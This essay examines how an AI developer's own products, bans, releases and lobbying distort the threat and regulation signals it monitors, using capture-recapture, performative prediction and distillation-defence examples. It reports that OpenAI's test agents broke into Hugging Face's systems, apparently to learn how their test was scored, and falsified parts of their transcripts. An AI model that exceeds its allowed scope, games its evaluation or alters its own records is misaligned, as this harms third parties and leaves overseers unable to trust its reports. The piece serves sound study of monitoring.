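A developer could forecast legislation better if it knew what campaigners were telling lawmakers in private. In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed several advocacy groups that had criticised it. One recipient was Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the nonprofit Encode, which supported the California bill SB 53. In October, he wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena covering his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using its legal fight with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics while the bill was under negotiation.

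OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the demands arose from Musk's lawsuit against the company. Encode had filed a brief in that case opposing OpenAI's restructuring, and Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group and whether Musk was involved. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only suggested ways to align it with other rules. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode.

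Kwon's explanation is reasonably convincing for questions about funding, but much less so for a request for documents about SB 53, a state transparency bill that had little to do with Musk's claims. OpenAI may not have meant to intimidate anyone, since lawyers often ask for more than they need. Even so, a small organisation may stop talking to legislators if it expects a company to read the messages later.

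A developer can learn most of what it needs to anticipate regulation from testimony, lobbying disclosures, published letters and voluntary conversations with critics. If its lawyers gain access to an advocacy group's private messages through a lawsuit, the developer should keep those messages from the staff who forecast and lobby on legislation.

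## How a developer's own products change the signals it observes

A developer's products change most of the things it monitors, much as its lobbying changes the law it is trying to forecast. Its usage data leave out everyone who uses something else, and its bans push some people towards other models. Its own models write some of the code, text and flaw reports that it counts. Rivals and governments react to its releases. In July 2026, one developer's own agents looked like an outside attacker. Any of these effects can make a threat seem to have grown or shrunk when it hasn't.

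### Usage data cover one company's customers

Anthropic wants its Economic Index to give early warning of economic disruption, and it publishes enough detail to show the limits of such data. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai and a million records from its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude. Both samples came from one week in November 2025. They don't cover the use of Claude through other companies' cloud services, rivals' models, or models that people run on their own computers.

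The people the index covers aren't typical workers. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) linked usage data to a survey of about 9,700 users. Roughly 30% of them had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. Transport, construction and food preparation workers were under-represented, so the index would be a poor early warning of job losses in those fields.

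The index also doesn't cover people who leave. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that conversations succeeded more often for people who had joined at least six months earlier than for newer users, by about 4 percentage points after allowing for differences in task, country and model. The earlier users may have learned to use Claude better, but Anthropic points out that it doesn't observe people who signed up a year ago and have since stopped.

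Departures alone could produce a difference of this size. Suppose 1,000 people join, and 700 of them succeed in 70% of their conversations while the other 300 succeed in 40%. The average success rate is 61%. If half of the less successful group leaves, the average rises to almost 65%, although nobody has learned anything. Departures matter even more for threat monitoring, because the people who leave include anyone who switched to a model that refuses less.

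A new product can move activity from one part of the data to another. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API traffic. Much of this work had moved to Claude Code, which sends its requests through the API. An analyst who saw only the Claude.ai figures might have wrongly concluded that programmers were losing interest. Claude Code also splits a job into smaller requests, and the index labels each one as a separate task, so the mix of tasks can change even if the work stays the same.

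Usage data can still follow outside events closely. In the United States, conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April 2026, the day before the filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply on 16 April. The deadline is public, so anyone can check the spike against it. A developer can't tell as easily whether a rise in suspicious requests comes from outside events or from a change in its own service, because hacking campaigns have no public schedule.

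Even a complete record of conversations would not show how people use the answers. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), the first paper on the index, acknowledges this limit. A user who asks for a program that scans a network might run it on an employer's computers, run it on a stranger's, or delete it. Outsiders who rely on the index also get the data late. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard still gave 26 June as its last update, although the company now samples conversations every day.

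### Bans move people to other models

The number of hostile actors a developer detects depends on how many exist, what share of them use its product, and what share of those it catches:

detections = actors × share using the product × detection rate

In an invented example, 1,000 hostile actors are active and 40% of them use the developer's product. The developer detects half of those, so it records 200. It then bans them and tightens its checks. A year later there are 1,200 hostile actors, but only 10% still use the product. The developer still detects half of those who do:

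before: 1,000 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 200

after: 1,200 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 60

Detections have fallen by 70% while the number of hostile actors has grown by 20%. If the developer assumes that 40% of them still use its product, it will estimate that only 300 remain, a quarter of the true number. Other changes would have produced the same 60 detections:

| What happened | Hostile actors | Share using the product | Detection rate | Detections |
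|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 40% | 50% | 200 |
| They moved to other models | 1,200 | 10% | 50% | 60 |
| Most of them gave up | 300 | 40% | 50% | 60 |
| They learned to hide | 1,000 | 40% | 15% | 60 |

If most of the banned actors gave up, the bans succeeded. If they learned to hide, the developer needs better detectors, but if they moved to other services, better detectors on its own service won't help. The number of detections can't show which of these happened. With 1,200 actors and a constant detection rate, detections fall if less than a third of the actors use the developer's service, even though the threat has grown.

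The actors who keep using the developer's models are probably not representative of the original group. Running a large open-weight model takes skill and money, so the most capable groups may find it easiest to switch to one. The developer would then see fewer and less sophisticated attacks, and might wrongly conclude that serious groups had lost interest in AI.

Bans can also raise the count of banned accounts. If 100 people each open three replacement accounts after their first ban, and the developer catches those too, it will have banned 400 accounts. If a report gives only the number of accounts, the threat would look four times as large as it is.

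In one well-documented case of displacement, the displaced user was a defender. While investigating a break-in in July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first tried frontier models through commercial services, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, and its AI agents did in hours what would usually take days.

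The companies whose models Hugging Face tried first would have seen a burst of attack commands, then refusals, then nothing. They would have seen the same pattern from an attacker who gave up. But Hugging Face continued the work on a model whose use no AI company could observe. The case shows that a capable user can switch models quickly and lose little. However, Hugging Face switched because of a refusal, not a ban, so the case doesn't show how often banned attackers switch.

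Anthropic's reported fall of 90 to 99% in the data taken by extraction campaigns is ambiguous for the same reason. The companies may have largely stopped copying, moved to another developer's models, or found ways to collect answers that Anthropic doesn't detect. Only records from other developers could show whether the traffic reappeared elsewhere.

### Counting the output of one's own models

A developer that monitors code repositories for signs of progress will increasingly count code written by AI models, including its own. Anthropic's workforce is an extreme case. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents were working six times as many hours as employees. The same research found that commits, the saved changes that programmers make to a codebase, rose about 5.1 times per engineer between December 2025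 and May 2026, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

Commits rose fivefold, but research may not have sped up by as much. Over the same months, deals closed per salesperson rose by a factor of 1.7 and hires per recruiter by a factor of 1.4. These are different kinds of work, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that output measured in small steps can grow much faster than finished results. If a rival's public commits quintupled, the developer might mostly be seeing the rival adopt the developer's own coding tools.

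The meaning of job advertisements also changes. The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. A competitor that followed Anthropic's advertisements for junior engineers might have thought the company was slowing down, although its technical hiring kept growing.

When people write with AI models, analysts who monitor forums find it harder to judge whether similar posts come from one group. Several people who each ask Claude to improve their English may sound like a single author, and one person can ask it for many different styles. This will remain difficult until someone can measure the changes in beliefs and writing style that come from many people using the same few models. Anthropic asks how to do this in its research agenda.

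Reports of software flaws are just as easy to misread. Suppose maintainers of popular programs usually receive reports of 100 new flaws a month, and the number rises to 400 after a developer gives them a model that is good at finding flaws. If the model found 280 of the 400, the other 120 represent an increase of 20%. An analyst who used the total would report a rise of 300%, and might mistake the maintainers' success in finding flaws for a wave of new attacks.

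Contamination also affects how a developer interprets rivals' models. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new hacking skill is easy or hard to build, and considers both equally likely. Each capable laboratory has an 80% chance of building it within a year if it is easy, and a 20% chance if it is hard. Three rivals build it within that year. If their successes are independent, each one multiplies the odds that the skill is easy by four, giving odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of about 98%.

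Suppose two of the rivals trained on the developer's answers and would have been equally likely to succeed in either case. Only the third rival's success is informative, so the odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. All three models still count when the developer measures how far the skill has spread, because users can get it from any of them. But a developer that wants to predict whether rivals can develop the next skill without its help should give far more weight to the rival that did its own research.

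Some developers also use their own models to measure usage. In Anthropic's Economic Index, Claude classifies the conversations and judges whether Claude completed each task. For the January edition, Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5 as the classifier. Anthropic says the choice of model tends to have a modest effect on the results, but a modest effect can be as large as the trend a monitoring team is looking for. If an old classifier catches 50% of hostile requests and a new one catches 60%, detections will rise by a fifth in the month of the upgrade even if users' behavior stays the same.

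### Reactions to a release

When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, a reaction Anthropic could see directly. Most reactions to a release are harder to distinguish from what would have happened anyway.

An Anthropic analyst tracking official statements about AI hacking would have correctly recorded AISI's finding about the jumps of April 2026 as a sign of growing danger. But one of the two models behind those jumps was Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. To estimate what other developers could do, the analyst would have had to exclude that model.

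Developing a frontier model takes months, so Mythos Preview is unlikely to explain why the other model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, existed or most of what it could do. But it might have affected when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, what OpenAI charged for it, or which customers got access to its riskiest abilities. Anthropic could therefore treat GPT-5.5's ability as largely independent evidence of progress, but should be more careful about drawing conclusions from its release date.

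A rival's release soon after a developer's launch is weak evidence that the rival was reacting to it. If the rival releases a major model every three months regardless of what anyone else does, there is about a one-in-three chance that a release will fall within 30 days after a given launch. A reaction becomes much more likely than a coincidence only if the pattern repeats or there is evidence that the rival changed its schedule.

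Holding a model back can cause reactions too. The Russian site iXBT reported that Anthropic delayed wide access to Mythos by four months because of the risk of cyberattacks. Anthropic's research agenda gives Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity initiative, as an example of threat analysis changing how the company releases technology. Such restrictions limit what attackers can do with the model, but every other laboratory also learns from them that the ability exists and that its developer considers it powerful.

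Suppose an open-weight laboratory responds to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview by moving 20 researchers to work on hacking capabilities, and matches the model in eight months instead of 12. The measured lag will shrink by four months, partly because of the announcement. A monitoring team that sees only the shorter lag might advise Anthropic to hurry its next release, which could provoke another response.

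If legislators hold a hearing because a developer has warned about its new model, the hearing is good evidence that a law has become more likely, but much weaker evidence that officials have independently found a new danger. The developer should therefore count the hearing when it forecasts regulation, but not as independent confirmation of its warning.

### The Hugging Face incident as a problem of attribution

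The break-in at Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July 2026. The company announced it on 16 July and said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack, taking many thousands of actions. Hugging Face had not identified the model, but suggested that the attacker might have used a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one.

Both suggestions were reasonable but wrong. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could hack. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest from a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards.

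OpenAI took several days to discover this. Its August technical report says that on 17 July the company contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test but saw no link to Hugging Face.

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials (digital keys to an account or system) among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them, but Hugging Face had already revoked them, as Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. A week after the attack ended, OpenAI concluded that its agents were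 the likely source, and it announced this on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

Each company had part of the information, as separate agencies did before Pearl Harbor. Hugging Face had a server name that OpenAI could have recognised at once. OpenAI had the tests and the stored files, but no reason to compare them with a break-in elsewhere until its own alarm went off.

In the meantime, other people could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still presented the attack as the work of an unidentified agent system. Anyone counting AI-enabled attacks would probably have recorded it as evidence that outside groups could now run a complex operation with little human help. That would have been an alarming sign that these capabilities had spread, especially if the model was open-weight.

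Once correctly attributed, the incident was evidence of what a frontier laboratory's unreleased model could do without its usual safeguards, but not of how far that ability had spread. A monitoring team that had lowered its estimate of the open-weight lag on 16 July should therefore have reversed that change on 21 July. OpenAI still expects outside attackers to adopt similar methods, so the advice to defenders to prepare for such attacks remains sound.

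A developer can reduce this risk by including itself among the suspects from the start. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that a highly automated attack came from an AI company's tests, and that five companies, including itself, are equally likely to be responsible. It would begin with a 4% chance that the agents were its own. If they were, a search of its files would find one of the victim's stolen credentials 90% of the time. If they weren't, it would find one only 0.1% of the time. After a match, the probability is:

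(0.04 × 0.90) / (0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.001) ≈ 0.97

Even a starting probability of 4% easily justifies an hour's search when the result could be this decisive.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part in the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to work out how their test was automatically scored. Investigators looking for a motive such as theft, espionage or ransom would not have arrived at that explanation.

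METR's work supports the account of what the agents did, but not OpenAI's account of how it traced them. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, but they did not examine the company's investigation process or check the claims in its report. The sequence of events from 17 to 20 July therefore comes from OpenAI, including its description of what Hugging Face told it.

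METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although only on a small scale. A developer that uses records of its agents' actions to rule itself out as the source may therefore be relying on evidence the agents have altered. Records from the victim, such as the server name in this case, are useful partly because the agents had less opportunity to change them.

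### When a prediction changes the data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) sets out a machine-learning theory that covers some of these problems. A prediction is performative if using it changes the data it is meant to predict. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic on one road can lead drivers to take another, which makes the forecast wrong.

Suppose a developer forecasts how many hostile accounts it will detect next month and assigns investigators accordingly. A higher forecast means more investigators and faster bans, which drive people away and reduce the number left to detect:

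detections = 300 − 0.5 × forecast

A forecast of 300 leads to 150 detections. If the developer uses each month's result as its next forecast, the next results are 225, then about 188, 206 and 197, approaching 200. A forecast of 200 leads to 200 detections, so the developer has no reason to change it.

Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, meaning that it is the best available model for the data that its own use produces. They contrast this with a *performatively optimal* model, which has the lowest error after taking into account how each possible model would change the data. In symbols, let DPR(θ, θ′) be the average error of model θ′ on the data that appear while the developer is using model θ. Then:

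- θ is stable if no other model θ′ makes DPR(θ, θ′) smaller
- θ is optimal if no other model has a smaller value of DPR(θ, θ)

If using a model doesn't affect the data, the stable models are the same as the optimal ones. Otherwise, a stable model can be much worse than an optimal one.

For instance, a developer might choose between two models for predicting attacks. Model A bans suspicious accounts immediately. Model B leaves them open for a week to see which ones work together. The table gives each model's error on the data that the developer collects under each policy:

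| Model in use when the developer collects the data | Error of model A | Error of model B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 14% |
| B | 12% | 6% |

While the developer uses A, it bans accounts before any groups become visible, so B has little to work with and performs worse. The developer keeps A. If it had adopted B, the groups would have shown up and the error would have fallen to 6%. A is stable, but B is optimal. (B also happens to be stable, so a developer that started with B would keep it.)

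More data of the same kind won't reveal the mistake. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a model as stable when the data it produces cannot show that it isn't the best. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) describes optimality as counterfactual, because it depends on the data that would have appeared if the developer had used a different model.

Repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the data don't respond too strongly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives the condition as:

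ε < γ / β

Here ε is how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit. γ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best setting, and β measures how much a change in the data alters the adjustments made in training. For squared error, the usual choice for forecasting a number, γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1.

In the forecast example, ε is 0.5, so the results settle. If the response were stronger, with detections equal to 440 − 1.2 × forecast, a forecast of 200 would still be exactly right. But if the developer started with a forecast of 210 and then used each month's detections as the next forecast, detections would be 188, then about 214, 183 and 221, with each error larger than the last. A developer in this position could change its staffing every month and make its forecasts steadily worse.

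Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a good result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* proves that in some problems the only stable model is the worst possible one. In its example, retraining leads to that model whenever ε is between half the limit and the full limit. Researchers still often aim for stability, because simple retraining can find a stable model and stability is easier to verify. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the stable and optimal models coincide under certain conditions.

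### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Economists described related problems in the 1970s. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. If a developer rewards its safety team for reducing the number of detections, the team can succeed by searching less thoroughly or by driving hostile actors to other services. The number of detections would then no longer be a useful measure of the threat. Performative prediction covers more cases, because a forecast can change the data even if nobody has made it a target.

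The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, is that patterns observed under an old policy may not predict the effects of a new one, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. In the displacement example, the developer detected one in five hostile actors before the bans. If it applied that ratio afterwards, it would estimate from its 60 detections that there were 300 actors instead of 1,200. A developer that compares models A and B using only data from A makes a similar mistake.

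### Where the formal theory doesn't fit

The convergence condition assumes that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data, but bans break this assumption. A developer may ban an account with a risk score of 80 but not one with a score of 79, and lowering the threshold slightly could make a whole group move to another service overnight. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common wherever people act on a threshold, although most earlier work on convergence assumed they didn't occur.

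*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the theory also typically assumes the data respond smoothly, instead of modelling the goals of those who respond. That assumption may be adequate for thousands of small-time scammers, whose individual choices average out. It is less suitable for a single company such as MiniMax, which can study a new rule and look for a way round it.

In the basic version, the data depend only on the model now in use. A real developer's data also depend on its past actions, because people remember earlier bans, and on every other developer's products. Open-weight models improve whether or not the developer changes anything. Outside conditions might change before repeated retraining produces a stable forecast, and a developer with three or four major releases a year has few rounds of retraining in which to reach one.

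The most serious mismatch is that the theory assumes the developer can eventually compare each prediction with the outcome. A developer can do this for detections on its own service, but it never sees the total number of hostile actors. In the displacement example, if the model forecasts 60 detections a month and the developer records 60, the model has no error. Retraining will leave it unchanged, even though 1,080 of the 1,200 hostile actors are using something else.

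## Separating outside change from the developer's own influence

Retraining on its own records won't help a developer find the actors it never sees. It has to add something those records lack, such as a date, a label, a comparison group or somebody else's data. The table lists five ways to do this, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Some are already common practice for other purposes, but using them to monitor threats is mostly a proposal, borrowed from economics, public health and ecology.

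| Correction | Main cost | What developers are known to do |
|---|---|---|
| Dated log of the developer's own actions | A few hours a week | They publish release dates and some changes of detector, but no log set against threat indicators |
| Marking their own agents and outputs | Changes to every tool that runs a model | Some coding tools label their work, but no developer has published threat counts that exclude it |
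| Staggered rollouts and comparison groups | Some users get a protection later | Gradual launches are routine, but using them to measure threats is a proposal |
| Indicators the developer can't affect | Outside data that answer the question less directly | Such data are public, but using them as a check on a developer's own counts is a proposal |
| Outside measurement | Access for outsiders and some loss of secrecy | Government institutes and METR test models, but pooling lists of hostile actors to estimate a total is a proposal |

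### A dated log

The log records everything the developer does that could move an indicator, including releases, price changes, new filters and waves of bans. Analysts mark the date of each action on every indicator's chart. The dates need to be exact. Anthropic saw MiniMax switch its traffic within a day of a Claude release, and analysts could not have linked the two events using a log that gave only the month.

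Anthropic made several changes of its own in autumn 2026. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that API accounts created since 31 August can no longer change some earlier parts of a conversation when they use the newest models. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that its filters block. That could reduce the number of blocked requests even if rivals want Claude's answers as much as before, because some failed attempts now cost them money.

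When a developer changes a detector, it can run the old and new versions side by side for a month. If the old one flags 250 accounts and the new one flags 300 in the same traffic, dividing later counts by 1.2 makes them comparable with earlier ones. Anthropic would need a correction like this to repeat its study of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, because it updated its detectors in response to the findings.

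A log of the developer's actions works best when those actions are few and far apart. If a developer makes 40 changes a year at random times and suspects its own influence for two weeks after each one, these periods will cover about 79% of the year, and analysts can find an internal explanation for almost anything. To prevent this, whoever makes a change should write down beforehand which indicators they expect it to move, in which direction and by roughly how much.

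### Marking the developer's own agents and outputs

A developer can give each of its agents a separate digital identity, send their traffic through known addresses and keep a register of what was running when. If another company reports an attack, staff can check the register within an hour. The agents must not be able to edit the register, since OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own transcripts. An address or a plain-text label is easy to imitate, so the agents should sign their requests with a cryptographic key, which lets outsiders verify the signatures but not forge them.

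Outputs are harder to mark. By default, Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as co-author to the code changes it saves, though users can turn this off. Such visible traces make it possible to count coding agents on public sites. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. For ordinary text, a developer can use a watermark, a slight statistical preference for certain words that software can detect with a secret key.

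Some watermarks disappear when people edit or paraphrase a model's output. If 300 of 1,000 forum posts carry a developer's watermark, and tests show that 60% of watermarks survive normal editing, the developer's model probably wrote about 500 of the posts (300 / 0.6). Subtracting only the 300 marked posts would leave 700 that seem independent, instead of about 500. The correction fails for people who deliberately remove watermarks, who are often the people a monitoring team most wants to identify.

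### Staggered rollouts and comparison groups

A developer can introduce a new filter for a randomly chosen half of its accounts and compare how suspicious requests change in each half, a calculation economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose each half sends 1,000 suspicious requests a week before the filter is introduced. Afterward, the filtered half sends 400 a week and the unfiltered half sends 800. Outside change seems to account for a drop of 200 in each half, and the filter for a further drop of 400 in the filtered half.

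This assumes that the filter doesn't affect the unfiltered half, which is doubtful when a hostile group can open new accounts. Outside events might have reduced each half to 600 requests, after which the filter drove 200 from the filtered half to the unfiltered half. The counts would again be 400 and 800, but the filter would only have moved requests, since the total would be 1,200 with or without it. Assigning linked accounts to the same half reduces the problem. Introducing the filter country by country also helps, although hostile groups can disguise their location.

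Anthropic introduced its protections against extraction gradually, but not at random. Accounts created after 31 August differ from older ones in many ways, including that new accounts are more likely to be fraudulent. For the most dangerous kinds of misuse, it would be hard to justify leaving half the accounts unprotected to get a clean comparison.

### Indicators the developer can't affect

Police records of cybercrime are one example. *Estimating the number of ransomware attacks*, a study of companies in the Netherlands, estimated that large companies suffered 138 attacks over four years and reported only 41.4% of them to the police. An AI developer's account bans are unlikely to change whether Dutch companies report attacks. As long as the reporting share stays near 41%, a 30% rise in reports means about a 30% rise in attacks, regardless of the developer's own count.

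Police data don't show which attackers used AI, so a rise in ransomware may have nothing to do with the spread of AI capabilities. The indicators a developer influences least are usually those furthest from its products, which also makes them less informative about AI. Decoy servers can provide more direct evidence of AI-driven attacks, although a developer's own stray agents could attack them too. A developer can also begin to influence an indicator that was once independent of it. For example, if it publishes a widely read warning about ransomware, victims may become more willing to report attacks to the police.

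### Outside measurement

Sarma and colleagues want funders to pay for continuous testing of AI capabilities outside the frontier laboratories, including tests that add new questions every month. They also argue that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. An outside body can correct for a developer's influence only if it collects its own evidence, because rechecking the developer's list of banned accounts will miss the same people the developer missed.

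Independent tests can also fail to show where a model's abilities came from. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that a US government centre rated Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far at hacking. Anthropic cites the result alongside its claim that Z.ai extracted these skills from American models. The assessment is good evidence of what GLM-5.3 can do, but it doesn't show how much of that ability came from Claude.

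### The fall in extraction that Anthropic reported

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic reported early evidence that its new defences had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, specifies that distillers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which are the text that Claude writes while working towards an answer. These tokens are especially valuable for training, but rivals can also train on ordinary answers, which this figure leaves out.

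Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises:

observed volume = true volume × chance of detection

In an invented case, distillers extract 1,000 million tokens a week and Anthropic detects half, or 500 million. Detected extraction later falls by 99%, to 5 million. But if Anthropic now detects only 5% of extraction, the true volume is 100 million tokens, a fall of 90%. The table gives the true fall for both ends of Anthropic's range.

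| Change in the chance of detection | True fall if the observed fall is 90% | True fall if the observed fall is 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 95% | 99.5% |
| Unchanged | 90% | 99% |
| Halved | 80% | 98% |
| Down to a tenth | No fall | 90% |

A change in either direction is plausible. Anthropic has added classifiers to detect attempts to extract reasoning, which may catch campaigns it used to miss. But it now sometimes bans accounts less than two hours after a campaign begins, so the campaigns that survive are probably those that look most like normal use. KultureGeek notes that Anthropic hasn't yet observed an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new defences. This could be because nobody has made one or because Anthropic missed it.

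Some of the defences block particular methods of extraction for all users, without having to detect anyone. For example, only the organisation that made a request to Claude Sonnet 5.5 can reuse the resulting reasoning, and older models with weaker protections can't reread the reasoning of newer ones. A large real fall in extraction is therefore likely, at least for reasoning extracted by known methods, but the evidence is too weak to distinguish a 90% fall from a 99% fall. The results rest on internal evaluations, and Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic doesn't know how long the protections will hold.

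The most useful additional evidence would be a direct measurement of the chance of detection. Anthropic could hire an outside team to run 50 imitation campaigns before a change in its defences and 50 after it, without telling the staff who look for them. If the staff caught 40 of the first 50 and 36 of the second, detection would have barely changed. If detection had fallen tenfold, they would have caught only about four of the second 50. It's too late to run the "before" campaigns for the October figures, but Anthropic could run the test around its next major change. The result would apply only to campaigns about as well disguised as the imitations.

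OpenAI has published a measure that doesn't depend on how much real extraction it detects. In an internal test, automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that a model had generated for an earlier request. OpenAI reports that their success rate fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. For reasoning generated in the current request, it fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. Running the same test on Claude would show whether its defences had become harder to beat, but not whether distillers had found a method the test doesn't include.

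Anthropic could also investigate accounts that no detector has flagged. A random sample would have to be very large, because distillers are rare. If investigators checked 10,000 accounts and found no distillers, the true share could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or 3,000 accounts on a service with 10 million. Investigators would be more efficient if they sampled mostly from accounts that share some features with known campaigns, such as heavy use at all hours, and then corrected the estimate for oversampling those accounts.

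Records from other developers would show whether the distillers had moved to other services. OpenAI says it acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in 2026 and that the pace rose significantly over the summer. This is weak evidence of a move from Claude, because most of the summer came before Anthropic's restrictions of 31 August. The increase may also reflect greater effort by OpenAI. A better test would compare the same operators' traffic on both services, week by week, from August to October.

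The performance of rivals' next models is a weaker test. Testifying to the US Senate in April, Toner (2026) found strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models, but called distillation far from the only factor behind their progress. A rival could therefore improve quickly after losing access to Claude, or stall for some other reason.

True volume can also fall for reasons unrelated to the defences. According to The Tribune, Anthropic found that some questions to Moonshot's Kimi models were passed on to Claude. This traffic would shrink if Kimi lost users or Moonshot answered more of the questions with its own model.

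A count of zero is even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cyber operations that all used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. If ten groups had misused those two models and Anthropic had a 20% chance of detecting each group, it would still have found none about 11% of the time. With a 50% chance, it would have found none only about once in a thousand times. The zero is reassuring only if Anthropic has good reason to believe its detection works on those models.

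### Estimating how many actors nobody has seen

Two developers can use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many hostile actors are missing from both. This method, called capture–recapture, is best known for counting animals. Researchers catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. The French mathematician Laplace used the same reasoning in 1786 to estimate the population of France, according to *On the Versatility of Capture-Recapture Modeling*.

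Imagine that one developer flags 2,000 actors in a month, another flags 1,500, and 600 appear on both lists. The first developer has therefore caught 600 of the second's 1,500, or 40%. If the second list is a fair sample of all hostile actors, the first developer has caught 40% of them, and the total is 2,000 / 0.4:

N = (2,000 × 1,500) / 600 = 5,000

Together the developers have seen 2,000 + 1,500 − 600 = 2,900 different actors, which leaves 2,100 that neither has seen. Random variation adds an error of only about 260 either way, and the assumptions are a much larger source of uncertainty. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an actor more or less likely to be on the other, that nobody joins or leaves during the count, and that the developers can tell when two records refer to the same actor.

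Careless actors break the first assumption, because both developers are more likely to catch them. Suppose there are 10,000 actors, of whom 2,000 are careless and 8,000 are careful. Each developer catches half the careless ones and 5% of the careful ones, for a total of 1,400. About 500 careless and 20 careful actors appear on both lists, so the formula gives 1,400 × 1,400 / 520, or about 3,800, which is more than 6,000 below the true number.

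If the developers can sort actors by how careful they are, they can make a separate estimate for each group. This gives 1,000 × 1,000 / 500 = 2,000 careless actors and 400 × 400 / 20 = 8,000 careful ones, which are the correct totals. In practice the sorting would be imperfect, and an overlap of 20 is small enough for chance to change the estimate of careful actors considerably.

Actors who use only one of the two services cause the opposite error. If there are really 5,000 actors but this habit halves the overlap from 600 to 300, the estimate doubles to 10,000. Missed matches also raise the estimate, to about 5,600 if the developers fail to recognise 60 of the 600 shared actors because those actors used different names and payment cards. Actors who avoid both services, for instance by running an open-weight model, can't appear on either list, so the estimate excludes them.

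Information sharing between developers can also make the estimate too low. OpenAI says it shares technical signs of extraction with other providers, and Anthropic does the same. If a tip from the first developer helps the second find 400 more of the actors on the first list, the second list grows to 1,900 and the overlap to 1,000. The estimate then falls from 5,000 to 3,800, although the number of actors has not changed. Each developer should therefore record how it found every actor and leave out those it found through the other's tips. Bans can also distort the count if they push actors from one service to the other, so both lists should cover the same short period.

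The companies that developers have publicly accused show how misleading an overlap calculation based on small numbers can be. Anthropic has named at least five: DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba and Z.ai. OpenAI has named DeepSeek and has linked Moonshot to a core part of the campaign described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, though without offering hard evidence, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. Both companies are also on Anthropic's list, so the formula gives an estimate of 5 × 2 / 2 = 5 companies in total, but the NSA, CISA and FBI have named a sixth, StepFun. Both developers probably look hardest at the best-known Chinese laboratories, which makes their lists overlap more than the formula assumes.

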